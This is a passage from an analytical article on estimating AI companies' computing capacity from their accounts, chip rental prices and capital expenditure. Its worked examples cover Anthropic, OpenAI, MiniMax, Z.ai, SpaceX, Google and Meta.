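| Other items, net | −$0.5 billion | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Net loss | $41.9 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

The other items, found by subtraction, are not part of the compute bill, and they were unusually large in the first half of 2026. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports $10.4 billion of other expenses over nine months, mainly from assets and liabilities that Anthropic recognised under financing agreements with its partners. Interest on the company's cash would have offset part of these expenses.

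The accumulated losses need the same correction, because thezvi attributes $113.2 billion of Anthropic's $132.9 billion deficit at the end of June to changes in fair value. That leaves $19.7 billion from everything else since the company began.

The operating loss is a better starting point because it leaves out these revaluations, but it still mixes cash and non-cash costs. Anthropic's operating expenses included $2.2 billion of stock-based compensation in the first half and about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations in the third quarter. It is safest to estimate compute from the compute expense itself and ignore the company's profit or loss.

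### The breakdowns from MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, went public in January 2026 and disclosed enough for Epoch AI to divide their spending into research compute, inference compute, staff and other costs. Epoch also published a column for Anthropic, based on press reports from before the prospectus. The table below uses the prospectus figures for Anthropic instead. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets.

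| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Anthropic, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 16,286 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 | 16,979 |
| Research compute | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) | At least 5,930 (35%) |
| Inference compute | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) | At most 3,020 (18%) |
| All compute | 180 (57%) | 192 (62%) | 8,945 (53%) |
| Staff | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) | No comparable figure |
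| Other | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) | No comparable figure |

The totals can mislead because they cover periods of different lengths. MiniMax and Z.ai have nearly the same compute bill, but MiniMax's covers nine months and Z.ai's covers a shorter period. MiniMax spent about $20 million per month and Z.ai about $32 million.

Compute accounts for 53% to 62% of expenses at all three companies, even though Anthropic's expenses are about fifty times as large. Excluding the $2.7 billion increase in partner fees from Anthropic's total would raise its compute share to 63%. A forecaster who knows only a developer's total expenses could reasonably start by assuming that 50% to 65% goes to compute. Three companies are a small sample, though, and a developer with a large advertising budget or its own data centres could easily fall outside that range.

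The split between research and inference is less comparable across companies. Anthropic's research figure includes internal use of Claude. Its inference figure adds the maximum for paying customers to the maximum for free ones, so it may include costs other than compute. Epoch's two compute categories don't list free users separately. If MiniMax recorded some of the inference for free users as marketing, that spending would be in "other", which is more than twice as large as MiniMax's inference compute. Z.ai's inference bill may be tiny partly because the company sells models that customers run on their own hardware. A low inference share therefore doesn't show that few people use a company's models.

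Epoch includes stock-based compensation in staff costs, so a cash-only figure from another company would look too low in comparison. The "other" category is what remains after subtracting the named categories, so any mistake in those ends up there.

### Revenue recorded gross or net

Cloud companies sell Claude to their customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, which records the full price as revenue and the fee as a sales and marketing expense. Accountants call this gross revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI used a net method for sales Microsoft made through its cloud, and recorded only OpenAI's 20% share. On a $100 sale, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI would have recorded $20.

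This affects a large part of Anthropic's business. Hindustan Times reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. If Anthropic had recorded only 20% of that amount as revenue, its total would have been $10 billion instead of $16.3 billion, even though the same customers would have made the same requests.

The compute bills also differ. Microsoft ran the models for these sales on its own machines, so OpenAI received its share of the revenue without paying for the inference. An analyst who applies Anthropic's ratio of compute to revenue to OpenAI's 2025 revenue would assign OpenAI a compute cost for sales on which it had none. Comparing only the companies' direct sales is better.

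Gross accounting also makes it easy to count partner fees as compute by mistake. Anthropic pays Amazon and Google both partner fees and rent for chips, and only the rent belongs in the compute bill.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

SpaceX reports its AI business as a segment, a part of the company with its own revenue and expenses in the accounts. That segment includes the social network X as well as SpaceXAI. X earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and it would need engineers and servers even if no one were training a model. Dividing the segment's whole cost by the price of a chip would treat X's staff costs as spending on chips. SpaceX's accounts can also include the cost of the data centres it rents to Anthropic. An analyst has to subtract X's costs to estimate what SpaceXAI spends, and exclude the capacity rented to Anthropic to estimate how much compute SpaceXAI uses.

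Alphabet, the parent of Google, discloses even less. It reports the cost of shared development of its general AI models in a line called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. The line also includes corporate costs such as finance and legal departments, philanthropy and some fines. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate total for Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory.

The $16.76 billion is not a reliable upper limit on Google's AI compute costs. It includes pay and costs unrelated to AI, but leaves out most of the computing that runs AI models for Search users and cloud customers, because Alphabet charges that to those businesses. Applying Anthropic's 2025 compute share of 58% would give $9.7 billion, but there is no reason to expect a mixture of AI research and corporate overhead to have the same cost structure as Anthropic. Estimates based on Google's chips are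 likely to be better than any based on this line.

### Which sources to trust

Audited accounts in a public filing are the most reliable source, because an outside accountant has checked them and the company faces legal liability for material errors. But reliability varies within a filing. Interim accounts in an American prospectus are normally unaudited, so Anthropic's $7.33 billion for 2025 has somewhat stronger support than its $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Measures such as the list-price value of internal use are not part of the financial statements. In the Chinese prospectuses, Epoch took total expenses and staff costs from the accountants' reports but compute from the main text.

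News coverage can also misreport an accurate filing. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing "in coming year", which makes a ten-year total look like an annual budget. Business Standard ran the same Reuters story with "coming years", and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives the period as a decade.

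Sworn testimony comes second. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, but they may be speaking from memory, rounding, or using "compute" more broadly than an accountant would. Lawyers ask about what matters to their case, so they may never ask which period or expenses a number covers.

Documents for investors rank third. They often contain detail that filings lack, but companies write them to raise money and fill them with projections. A figure for a year that is nearly over deserves much more weight than one for the year after. The plan that The Decoder described in November 2025 projected that Anthropic would earn $4.7 billion that year, close to the eventual $4.59 billion, and $15.2 billion in 2026, which the company passed by June.

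Press leaks rank last, although their quality varies widely. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors therefore treat the figures as reported rather than filed. They are $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which are consistent to within rounding. Leaked audited accounts that a newspaper has verified are probably better evidence than a projection the company showed to investors, but the coverage includes only part of the document. For example, close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, and that amount isn't a measure of compute because OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue.

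An accurate leak may cover only part of a company's compute spending. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, also by Zitron, put Anthropic's payments to Amazon's cloud business at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. He warned that he had no figures for Google's cloud. Anthropic's compute bill for those months turned out to be $4.38 billion, so the Amazon figure left out about 40% of it.

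An analyst can check whether the numbers in any of these sources add up. Anthropic's compute bill was $18.8 billion for nine months and $8.95 billion for the first six. That leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, which rules out the $5 billion that Khaleej Times reported.

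## From spending on rented compute to a number of chips

Companies that rent AI chips normally pay by the chip-hour. An analyst with a compute bill and a plausible hourly price can therefore estimate capacity with one division:

H100e at a date = yearly spending rate at that date ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. In 2024, for example, xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. At $2 an hour, the price that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes, renting one H100 for a year costs $17,520, and renting all 20,000 costs about $350 million. An analyst who knew only the annual spending and the hourly price could divide $350 million by $17,520 to get about 20,000 chips.

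Large developers usually reserve chips for months or years and pay even for idle hours, so the result is the number of chips available to them. For a customer who rents chips only when needed, the same division gives the average number in use.

### Turning a year's bill into a year-end rate

A full year's bill leads only to the year's average number of chips, which for a fast-growing company is well below the number in December. The growth formula for capacity also works for spending, and turned round it gives the rate at the end of the year:

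year-end rate = year's total × ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g)

Here g is the factor by which spending grows during the year. Dividing one year's total spending by the previous year's gives an estimate of g.

Epoch AI used this approach to estimate Anthropic's chip count at the end of 2024, because nobody had published a power figure for the company at that date. According to press reports, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, a 2.7-fold increase. A smooth curve through both totals gives a spending rate of about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024.

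Epoch's central estimate is lower, at $3.58 billion, because it assumes spending rose more steeply within 2025 than the two totals imply. With the 2025 total fixed, a steeper rise means a lower starting point. The rate could have been from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, depending on the shape of the spending curve.

Epoch based its estimate of the hourly price on one-year H100 rentals, whose price fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it signs longer contracts and rents cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. But its bill may include costs besides chips, which would raise the effective price. Epoch settled on $1.95 an hour, with a likely range of $1.50 to $2.50.

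$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

Using the year's $2.5 billion instead would have given 146,000 H100e, 30% too low. The hourly price matters even more. At a spending rate of $3.58 billion, $1.50 an hour gives 272,000 H100e and $2.50 gives 163,000. Epoch's 90% range, which also allows for errors in the spending figures, is 145,000 to 298,000.

### OpenAI by spending and by power

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity in gigawatts for several years running, so its figures can be used to check the spending method.

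OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A smooth curve through those totals gives a rate of about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, and a curve through the 2025 and 2026 totals gives a rate of about $27 billion a year for the same date. Epoch's spending model puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.64 million H100e. At $24 billion a year, the price is about $1.70 per H100e per hour.

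In the power method, Epoch AI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI gave for the end of 2025 and converts them in three steps, without using a price.

Epoch first adjusts the figure for rounding, possible inaccuracy and the chance that it includes cooling and other facility loads, which gives 1,950 megawatts of IT power. To work out which chips use that power, Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier, because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips and keeps them for years. Finally, it divides the power assigned to each type of chip by what one such chip draws, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, and converts the resulting chip counts into H100e.

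An H100 draws about 1,453 watts on this basis. A GB200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e, compared with about 690 for a megawatt of H100s. A mix of three H100s or H200s for every two Blackwell chips, close to Epoch's mix for OpenAI, provides about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch's full calculation, which also includes older and less efficient A100s, gives 1.74 million.

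| OpenAI's capacity | From spending (90% range) | From power (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |

The two results for 2025 differ by only 6%. This close agreement must be partly luck, since each result could easily be off by a quarter or more. For 2024, the spending method gives a result about a third higher than the power method does.

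The spending total may explain part of the 2024 gap. It rests on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI built the total from $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI was spreading the research computing cost over "multiple years", so Epoch assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Counting the $1 billion once would cut the 2024 total by 15% but the year-end rate by 9%, because a lower 2024 total also implies faster growth afterwards.

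Rounding also matters more in 2024. A figure of 0.6 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.55 to 0.65, or 8% either way, while the same rounding changes 1.9 gigawatts by less than 3%. If both errors narrowed the gap, it would shrink from about 32% to 11%. A high price could account for the rest, but closing the whole gap through price alone would take about $3 an hour, and one-year contracts cost around $2 at the time.

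Epoch relies on the power model for OpenAI because the company disclosed its capacity for the exact dates in question. This seems right, but the power method can also be badly wrong. If the 1.9 gigawatts covered whole data centres, which Epoch gives a 10% chance, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e.

The method also needs a reasonable guess about which chips the company runs. Anthropic rents many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of its fleet. Raising the Trainium2 share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 by only about 15%, from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million. A comparable uncertainty about price would affect an estimate based on spending far more.

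### What a developer pays per hour

The estimated number of chips is inversely proportional to the assumed price, so an analyst who assumes half the true price gets twice the true number of chips. The easiest prices to look up are usually the wrong ones for a large AI developer.

*The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing, divides the rental market by contract length. On-demand customers rent for hours or weeks at posted prices. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The big developers dominate contracts of four to five years, often for clusters drawing 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power about 24,000 or 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Buyers and sellers negotiate these contracts privately, so their prices rarely appear in public listings.

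Longer contracts are usually much cheaper. In the last quarter of 2024, an H100 cost $2.85 to $3.15 an hour on demand and $1.90 to $2.10 on a one-year contract. In August 2025 the one-year price was $1.50 to $2.00, while a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI cites put three-year rentals at $1.30.

The price of rented compute also depends on when the contract was signed. A developer's bill in any year combines contracts from several years, but a current price quote applies only to new rentals. This may be why OpenAI's implied average of $1.70 was well above the $1.34 that Epoch estimates for new long contracts in 2025. At $1.34, OpenAI's year-end spending would have bought almost 2.1 million H100e, about 20% more than the power method allows.

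Prices also vary with the generation of the chip. The August 2025 survey gave three-year prices for four Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | H100e per chip | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | 1.00 | $1.30 |
| H200 | $1.60 | 1.00 | $1.60 |
| GB200 | $3.30 | 2.53 | $1.30 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | 2.53 | $1.57 |

Epoch's $1.34 is the median of a range a little below these prices. Epoch made that estimate for Meta, whose cloud contracts ran for about six years. The table's units are also easy to mix up. Dividing a GB200 bill by $3.30 an hour gives a number of GB200s, and reading that number as H100e would understate capacity by 60%.

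The price gap between chip generations changes over time. The venture capitalist Tunguz found that the gap between the hourly prices of Nvidia's B200 and its older H200 narrowed to $0.28 in November 2025, then widened to $1.80 in the spring of 2026. A B200 performs more than twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H200, so in November it cost far less to rent per H100e. An analyst using H100 or H200 prices would have underestimated the capacity of a company renting mostly Blackwell chips such as the B200.

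Custom chips can be cheaper still. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200, which has a similar peak speed. But a developer renting TPUs benefits only to the extent that Google passes the saving on, and the coverage of Anthropic's prospectus doesn't include what Anthropic pays for each type of chip.

Extra items on a compute bill have the opposite effect. Rental quotes normally cover the server around the chip, but the bill may also include storage, data transfer, ordinary processors and separately leased buildings. If these make up 10% of the bill and the analyst's price excludes them, the estimate of capacity will be about 11% too high.

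Advance payments can also distort a bill. SemiAnalysis' contract prices assume that the customer pays about 25% up front. A report of cash paid to cloud companies may therefore include money for chips that arrive later. The expense line in the accounts avoids this problem.

### Rental prices from 2023 to late 2026

The longest of the price series comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines survey data with prices from many cloud companies and marketplaces, and gives the largest cloud companies more weight. The ranges below cover the middle half of its H100 prices.

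| Date | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70 to $3.40 | No figure | No figure |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50 to $3.10 | No figure | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90 to $2.10 | $2.85 to $3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45 to $1.95 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50 to $2.05 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00 to $2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
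| April 2026 | $2.10 to $2.70 | Sold out | No figure |

The one-year price fell by almost half between early 2023 and October 2025. The midpoint of the price range then rose 38%, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. Most people in the market had expected the price to keep falling as cloud companies installed Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. AI agents that write code and carry out long tasks were using far more computing, as were image and video generators. Memory prices had also risen sharply, and server makers raised their prices by even more than their costs had increased. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new clusters, which left fewer chips available as demand grew.

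The composite index reflected none of this. It fell by four cents over the same months, so a forecaster relying on it would have thought the market was flat. On-demand providers tend to keep their prices fixed while their chips sell out, so a shortage can reduce availability long before it affects posted prices.

Evidence for the rest of 2026 is patchier. The data firm Ornn's H100 rental price peaked at $2.94 an hour on 25 May and then fell by between 3% and 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction index of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. For the same bill, using the advertised price gives an estimate of 22% fewer chips than using the transaction index.

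Rental prices rose much more for newer chips than for the H100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn in October 2026. Since January, rental prices had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. If those figures are right, a B200 became about 63% more expensive relative to an H100 in under a year, which removed much of its price advantage per H100e.

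Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that posted prices also rose, with the median on-demand price for the latest generation of chips going from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. These medians are hard to use in a compute estimate because the set of listings changes from month to month and the latest-generation group includes the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

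No single price works for all of 2026, because contracts from 2025 were still running at well under $2 per H100e-hour while companies short of capacity were paying several times as much for new chips.

### SpaceX's contract with Google

On 5 June 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing to Google for $920 million a month. The contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, the chips Nvidia sells for AI), according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Because both the bill and the number of chips are public, readers can calculate the price per chip instead of assuming it.

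The fee comes to $11.04 billion a year, or $11.46 per chip-hour. Epoch AI assumes the chips are Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s.

$11.04 billion ÷ (280,000 × 8,760) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

That is more than three times the $1.34 that Epoch uses for long contracts in 2025. Someone who knew only Google's payments and applied the 2025 price would have concluded that Google was renting about 940,000 H100e.

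The contents of the contract explain little of this. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* lists processors, memory and the other components needed for AI work alongside the GPUs, but any working cluster needs those, and ordinary rental prices generally include the server around the chip.

The timing explains more, because Google was paying SpaceX for chips it could have within months, when most of the alternatives would have arrived later. SemiAnalysis reported in April that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's cloud, more than Google later agreed to pay SpaceX. Google described the SpaceX chips as "bridge capacity" to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses.

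Market prices alone probably don't account for the full $11.46, though. B200 prices had risen 120% by October, and the same increase would take the GB200's three-year price from $3.30 to $7.26. Google is paying 58% more than that.

The terms for ending the contract may account for some of the remainder. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports from SpaceX's filing that after 31 December 2026 either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Google could be out by about the end of March 2027, having paid for six months at the full rate. It would have paid $5.5 billion, less than a fifth of the $30.4 billion the contract is worth if it runs to the end. Because Google might leave early, the price should be closer to that of a short-term rental than a three-year one. SpaceX can leave too, which ought to lower the price Google is willing to pay. Neither company has explained how they set the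 fee, so we can only guess how much each factor affected it.

SpaceX charges some customers less than this per chip. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is renting about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, less than half the price for each, although many of those chips are older.

Google's early payments need to be treated separately because SpaceX was due to deliver the chips gradually through September at a reduced fee. If SpaceX failed to deliver them all by 30 September, Google could end the deal after a further month or keep fewer chips for a proportionally smaller fee. A lower payment in either company's accounts could therefore mean fewer chips rather than a lower price per chip.

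### Anthropic in the middle of 2026

Anthropic's compute bill grew from $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.86 billion in the third, a factor of 1.77. The growth formula works for quarters as well as years, and a smooth curve through these two bills gives a spending rate of about $29 billion a year at the end of June.

| Price per H100e-hour | Where the price comes from | Implied capacity, end of June |
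|---|---|---|
| $1.34 | Long contracts signed in 2025 | 2.5 million H100e |
| $1.95 | Epoch's price for Anthropic in 2024 | 1.7 million H100e |
| $2.40 | One-year H100 contracts, April 2026 | 1.4 million H100e |
| $4.50 | SpaceX's contract with Google | 740,000 H100e |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than three, even though the spending comes from Anthropic's own prospectus.

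Other evidence narrows the range. Epoch AI estimates from power figures that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, added around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 1 would have added another 280,000 if all of it was available to Anthropic by the end of June. The total is about 1.67 million, not counting part of Colossus 2 or any new chips from Google.

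The $4.50 price can't apply to the whole bill, because Anthropic would have lost more than a third of its capacity in six months while its spending rose sharply. The $2.40 price also looks too high, but it remains possible because the estimate of capacity at the end of 2025 could be as low as 842,000 H100e. At $1.34, Anthropic would have doubled its capacity in six months. That would be fast even for Anthropic, and some of its spending was certainly at higher prices.

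A mixture of prices is more realistic, because about half of the third-quarter bill went on short-term commitments. Suppose that by the end of June half of the $29 billion was already going on short-term capacity at Google's price of $4.50, and the other half on long contracts at $1.34. The long contracts would cover 1.24 million H100e and the short-term capacity 370,000, for a total of about 1.6 million.

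The average price in this example is $2.07, not the $2.92 midpoint of the two prices, because the half of the spending at the lower price pays for most of the chips. Using $2.92 would give only 1.1 million H100e, fewer than Epoch estimates Anthropic had six months earlier.

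## From capital expenditure to a number of chips

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their AI laboratories use. Their purchases appear in the accounts as capital expenditure, mixed with everything else the company built or bought that year. The conversion to chips takes two steps:

H100e bought = capex × AI share × hardware share ÷ hardware cost per H100e

H100e running at a date = H100e owned one deployment lag earlier

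The AI share removes spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary servers. The hardware share removes spending on land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. The deployment lag accounts for the time between a chip's sale and its first use.

Meta spent $72 billion on capex in 2025 but doesn't report how much of it went to AI, so this example assumes 70%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, is IT hardware. A gigawatt of server power can run about 546,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which equal 1.38 million H100e. The IT hardware therefore costs about $21,700 per H100e.

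$72 billion × 0.70 × 0.68 ÷ $21,700 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI estimates from chipmakers' sales that Meta's fleet grew by about 1.48 million H100e that year. The two results differ by only 7%, but an AI share of 60% would have given 1.35 million, and Meta publishes nothing that rules out a share that low. Meta also bought some older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), which cost more per H100e.

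The same shares would give poor results for some other companies. Amazon has the highest capex of the large cloud companies, but Epoch AI notes that a large minority of it pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Oracle leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its capex buys equipment, so a hardware share of 68% would undercount its chips. A company that is expanding quickly may also pay for buildings a year or more before it fills them.

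### The cost of a gigawatt

Published costs per gigawatt range from under $30 billion to almost $50 billion. Techflie's *Why Nvidia is worth 5 trillion* (2025) reports an estimate of about $35 billion from the investment research firm Bernstein, with 39% going to GPUs. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, mechanical and electrical systems account for close to another third, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers.

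The server maker Foxconn gives a higher figure for data centres using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports Foxconn's figure as up to $47 billion per gigawatt, with 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each. *Everything that is built around the chips*, a newsletter from the Indian broker Groww, puts the building and its supporting systems at $11.3 million per megawatt, or about 40% of the total.

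| Estimate | Total per gigawatt | Part for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Groww, 2026 | About $28 billion (implied) | About 60%, chips and servers |
| Bernstein, 2025 | About $35 billion | 39%, GPUs alone |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | 68%, all IT hardware |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | Up to $47 billion | About 69%, server racks |

Much of the disagreement may come from which equipment's power is counted in the gigawatt. Epoch AI's *GPUs power usage in AI data centers* distinguishes the power of the GPUs, the servers containing them, all the IT equipment and the whole facility. The table below shows the cost per gigawatt of a single data centre full of GB200s on each of these measures, based on Epoch's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The last row assumes that cooling and other facility loads add 14% to the IT power.

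| What the gigawatt measures | Power per GB200 | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 1,200 watts | $67 billion |
| Servers | 1,833 watts | $44 billion |
| All IT equipment | 2,090 watts | $39 billion |
| Whole facility | About 2,380 watts | $34 billion |

Bernstein and Epoch may agree about the total. If Bernstein's gigawatt is facility power, its $13.7 billion for GPUs buys about 420,000 GB200s at $32,500 each, which is close to the prices other analysts report. If the gigawatt is IT power, each GB200 would cost only $28,500.

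Estimates of facility overhead also vary. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter power* multiplies the chips' own power rating by 2.5 to calculate the power needed by all the AI chips sold by 2025. Using that multiplier would put a GB200 at 3,000 watts and lower the last row of the table to $27 billion.

The hardware shares differ mainly because they cover different equipment. Bernstein's 39% is for GPUs, so it should be used with the price of a GPU. Epoch's 68% also covers servers and networking, so the price per chip should include them. Dividing Epoch's $30 billion by a GPU price of $37,000 would overestimate the number of chips by almost half.

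The cost per gigawatt also changes with each generation of chips. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 6,600 GB200 racks, which SemiAnalysis priced at $3.2 million to $3.5 million each. Foxconn's gigawatt holds about half as many racks, at nearly three times the price per rack.

Some figures leave out the chips altogether. SpaceX deleted a cost for its AI infrastructure from its prospectus, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that the investment would pay for itself in 2.2 months even at double that cost. At Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month, this implies that the deleted cost was about $1.4 billion. Colossus 1 alone has 230,000 GPUs, so that would be about $6,000 per GPU, far less than the purchase price.

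### Chip prices and custom chips

A company that designs its own chips pays much less for the same peak speed. Epoch AI has compiled prices for both in-house and third-party chips from company statements, press reports and analysts' estimates.

| Chip | Price to the owner | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000 to $42,000 | 2.53 | $13,000 to $16,600 |
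| Google TPUv7 | About $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |

The difference is mostly profit margin. Nvidia's B200, the GPU in a GB200, costs about $6,400 to make, and a TPUv7 with a similar peak speed costs $4,600 to $5,500. What the buyer pays depends on the seller's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, earns a margin of around 60%, so Google pays about 2.5 times the production cost. Nvidia earns a margin of 75% to 80%, so its customers pay four to five times the cost. Amazon owns the firm that designs Trainium and pays its outside design partners relatively little. These prices exclude what Google and Amazon spend on their own chip designers.

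Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Epoch's estimates imply that Google's TPU fleet grew by about 2.8 million H100e that year, at a cost of roughly $4,400 each. Dividing the same spending by the GB200's price per H100e would give only about 850,000 H100e.

The saving on a whole data centre is smaller, because a custom chip still needs a building, power and networking. At Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt, a site full of GB200s costs about $32,000 per H100e, and the GPUs account for less than half of that. Replacing them with chips at the TPUv7's price would lower the total by about 30% if all other costs stayed the same.

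### From chipmakers' revenue to owners

Another way to count chips is to use chipmakers' accounts instead of the buyer's capex. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price.

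Epoch's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The errors partly cancel, so the model's total in H100e is about 7% below Huang's.

The prices are less certain than the revenue. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of the revenue to them, which would mean a price closer to $30,000. Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers rather than chips, which may explain part of the gap.

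The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each company's share. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates shares of about 21% for Microsoft in 2025, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, they receive more chips per dollar than the average price implies, by a factor of

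(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Comparing these shares with capex can reveal mistakes. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 11% in 2024, which implied that around 30% of Meta's capex went to Nvidia. Keeping the 11% for 2025 would have implied that this fraction fell while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to 13%, which is sensible but still a judgement.

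Amazon rents out its chips instead of selling them, so it has no comparable sales revenue. In early January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It used satellite images and company statements to count about a million at two large campuses, then guessed what fraction of the total these were. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was too high, at about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. It is unclear whether "landed" means delivered or in operation.

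Google's TPUs fall between these cases. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and custom processors made up around 65% of it. Epoch attributes roughly 90% of that portion to Google, or about $12 billion. But Broadcom doesn't publish TPU prices, so Epoch estimates them from the cost of silicon, memory and packaging, plus an assumed margin.

### The wait before chips run

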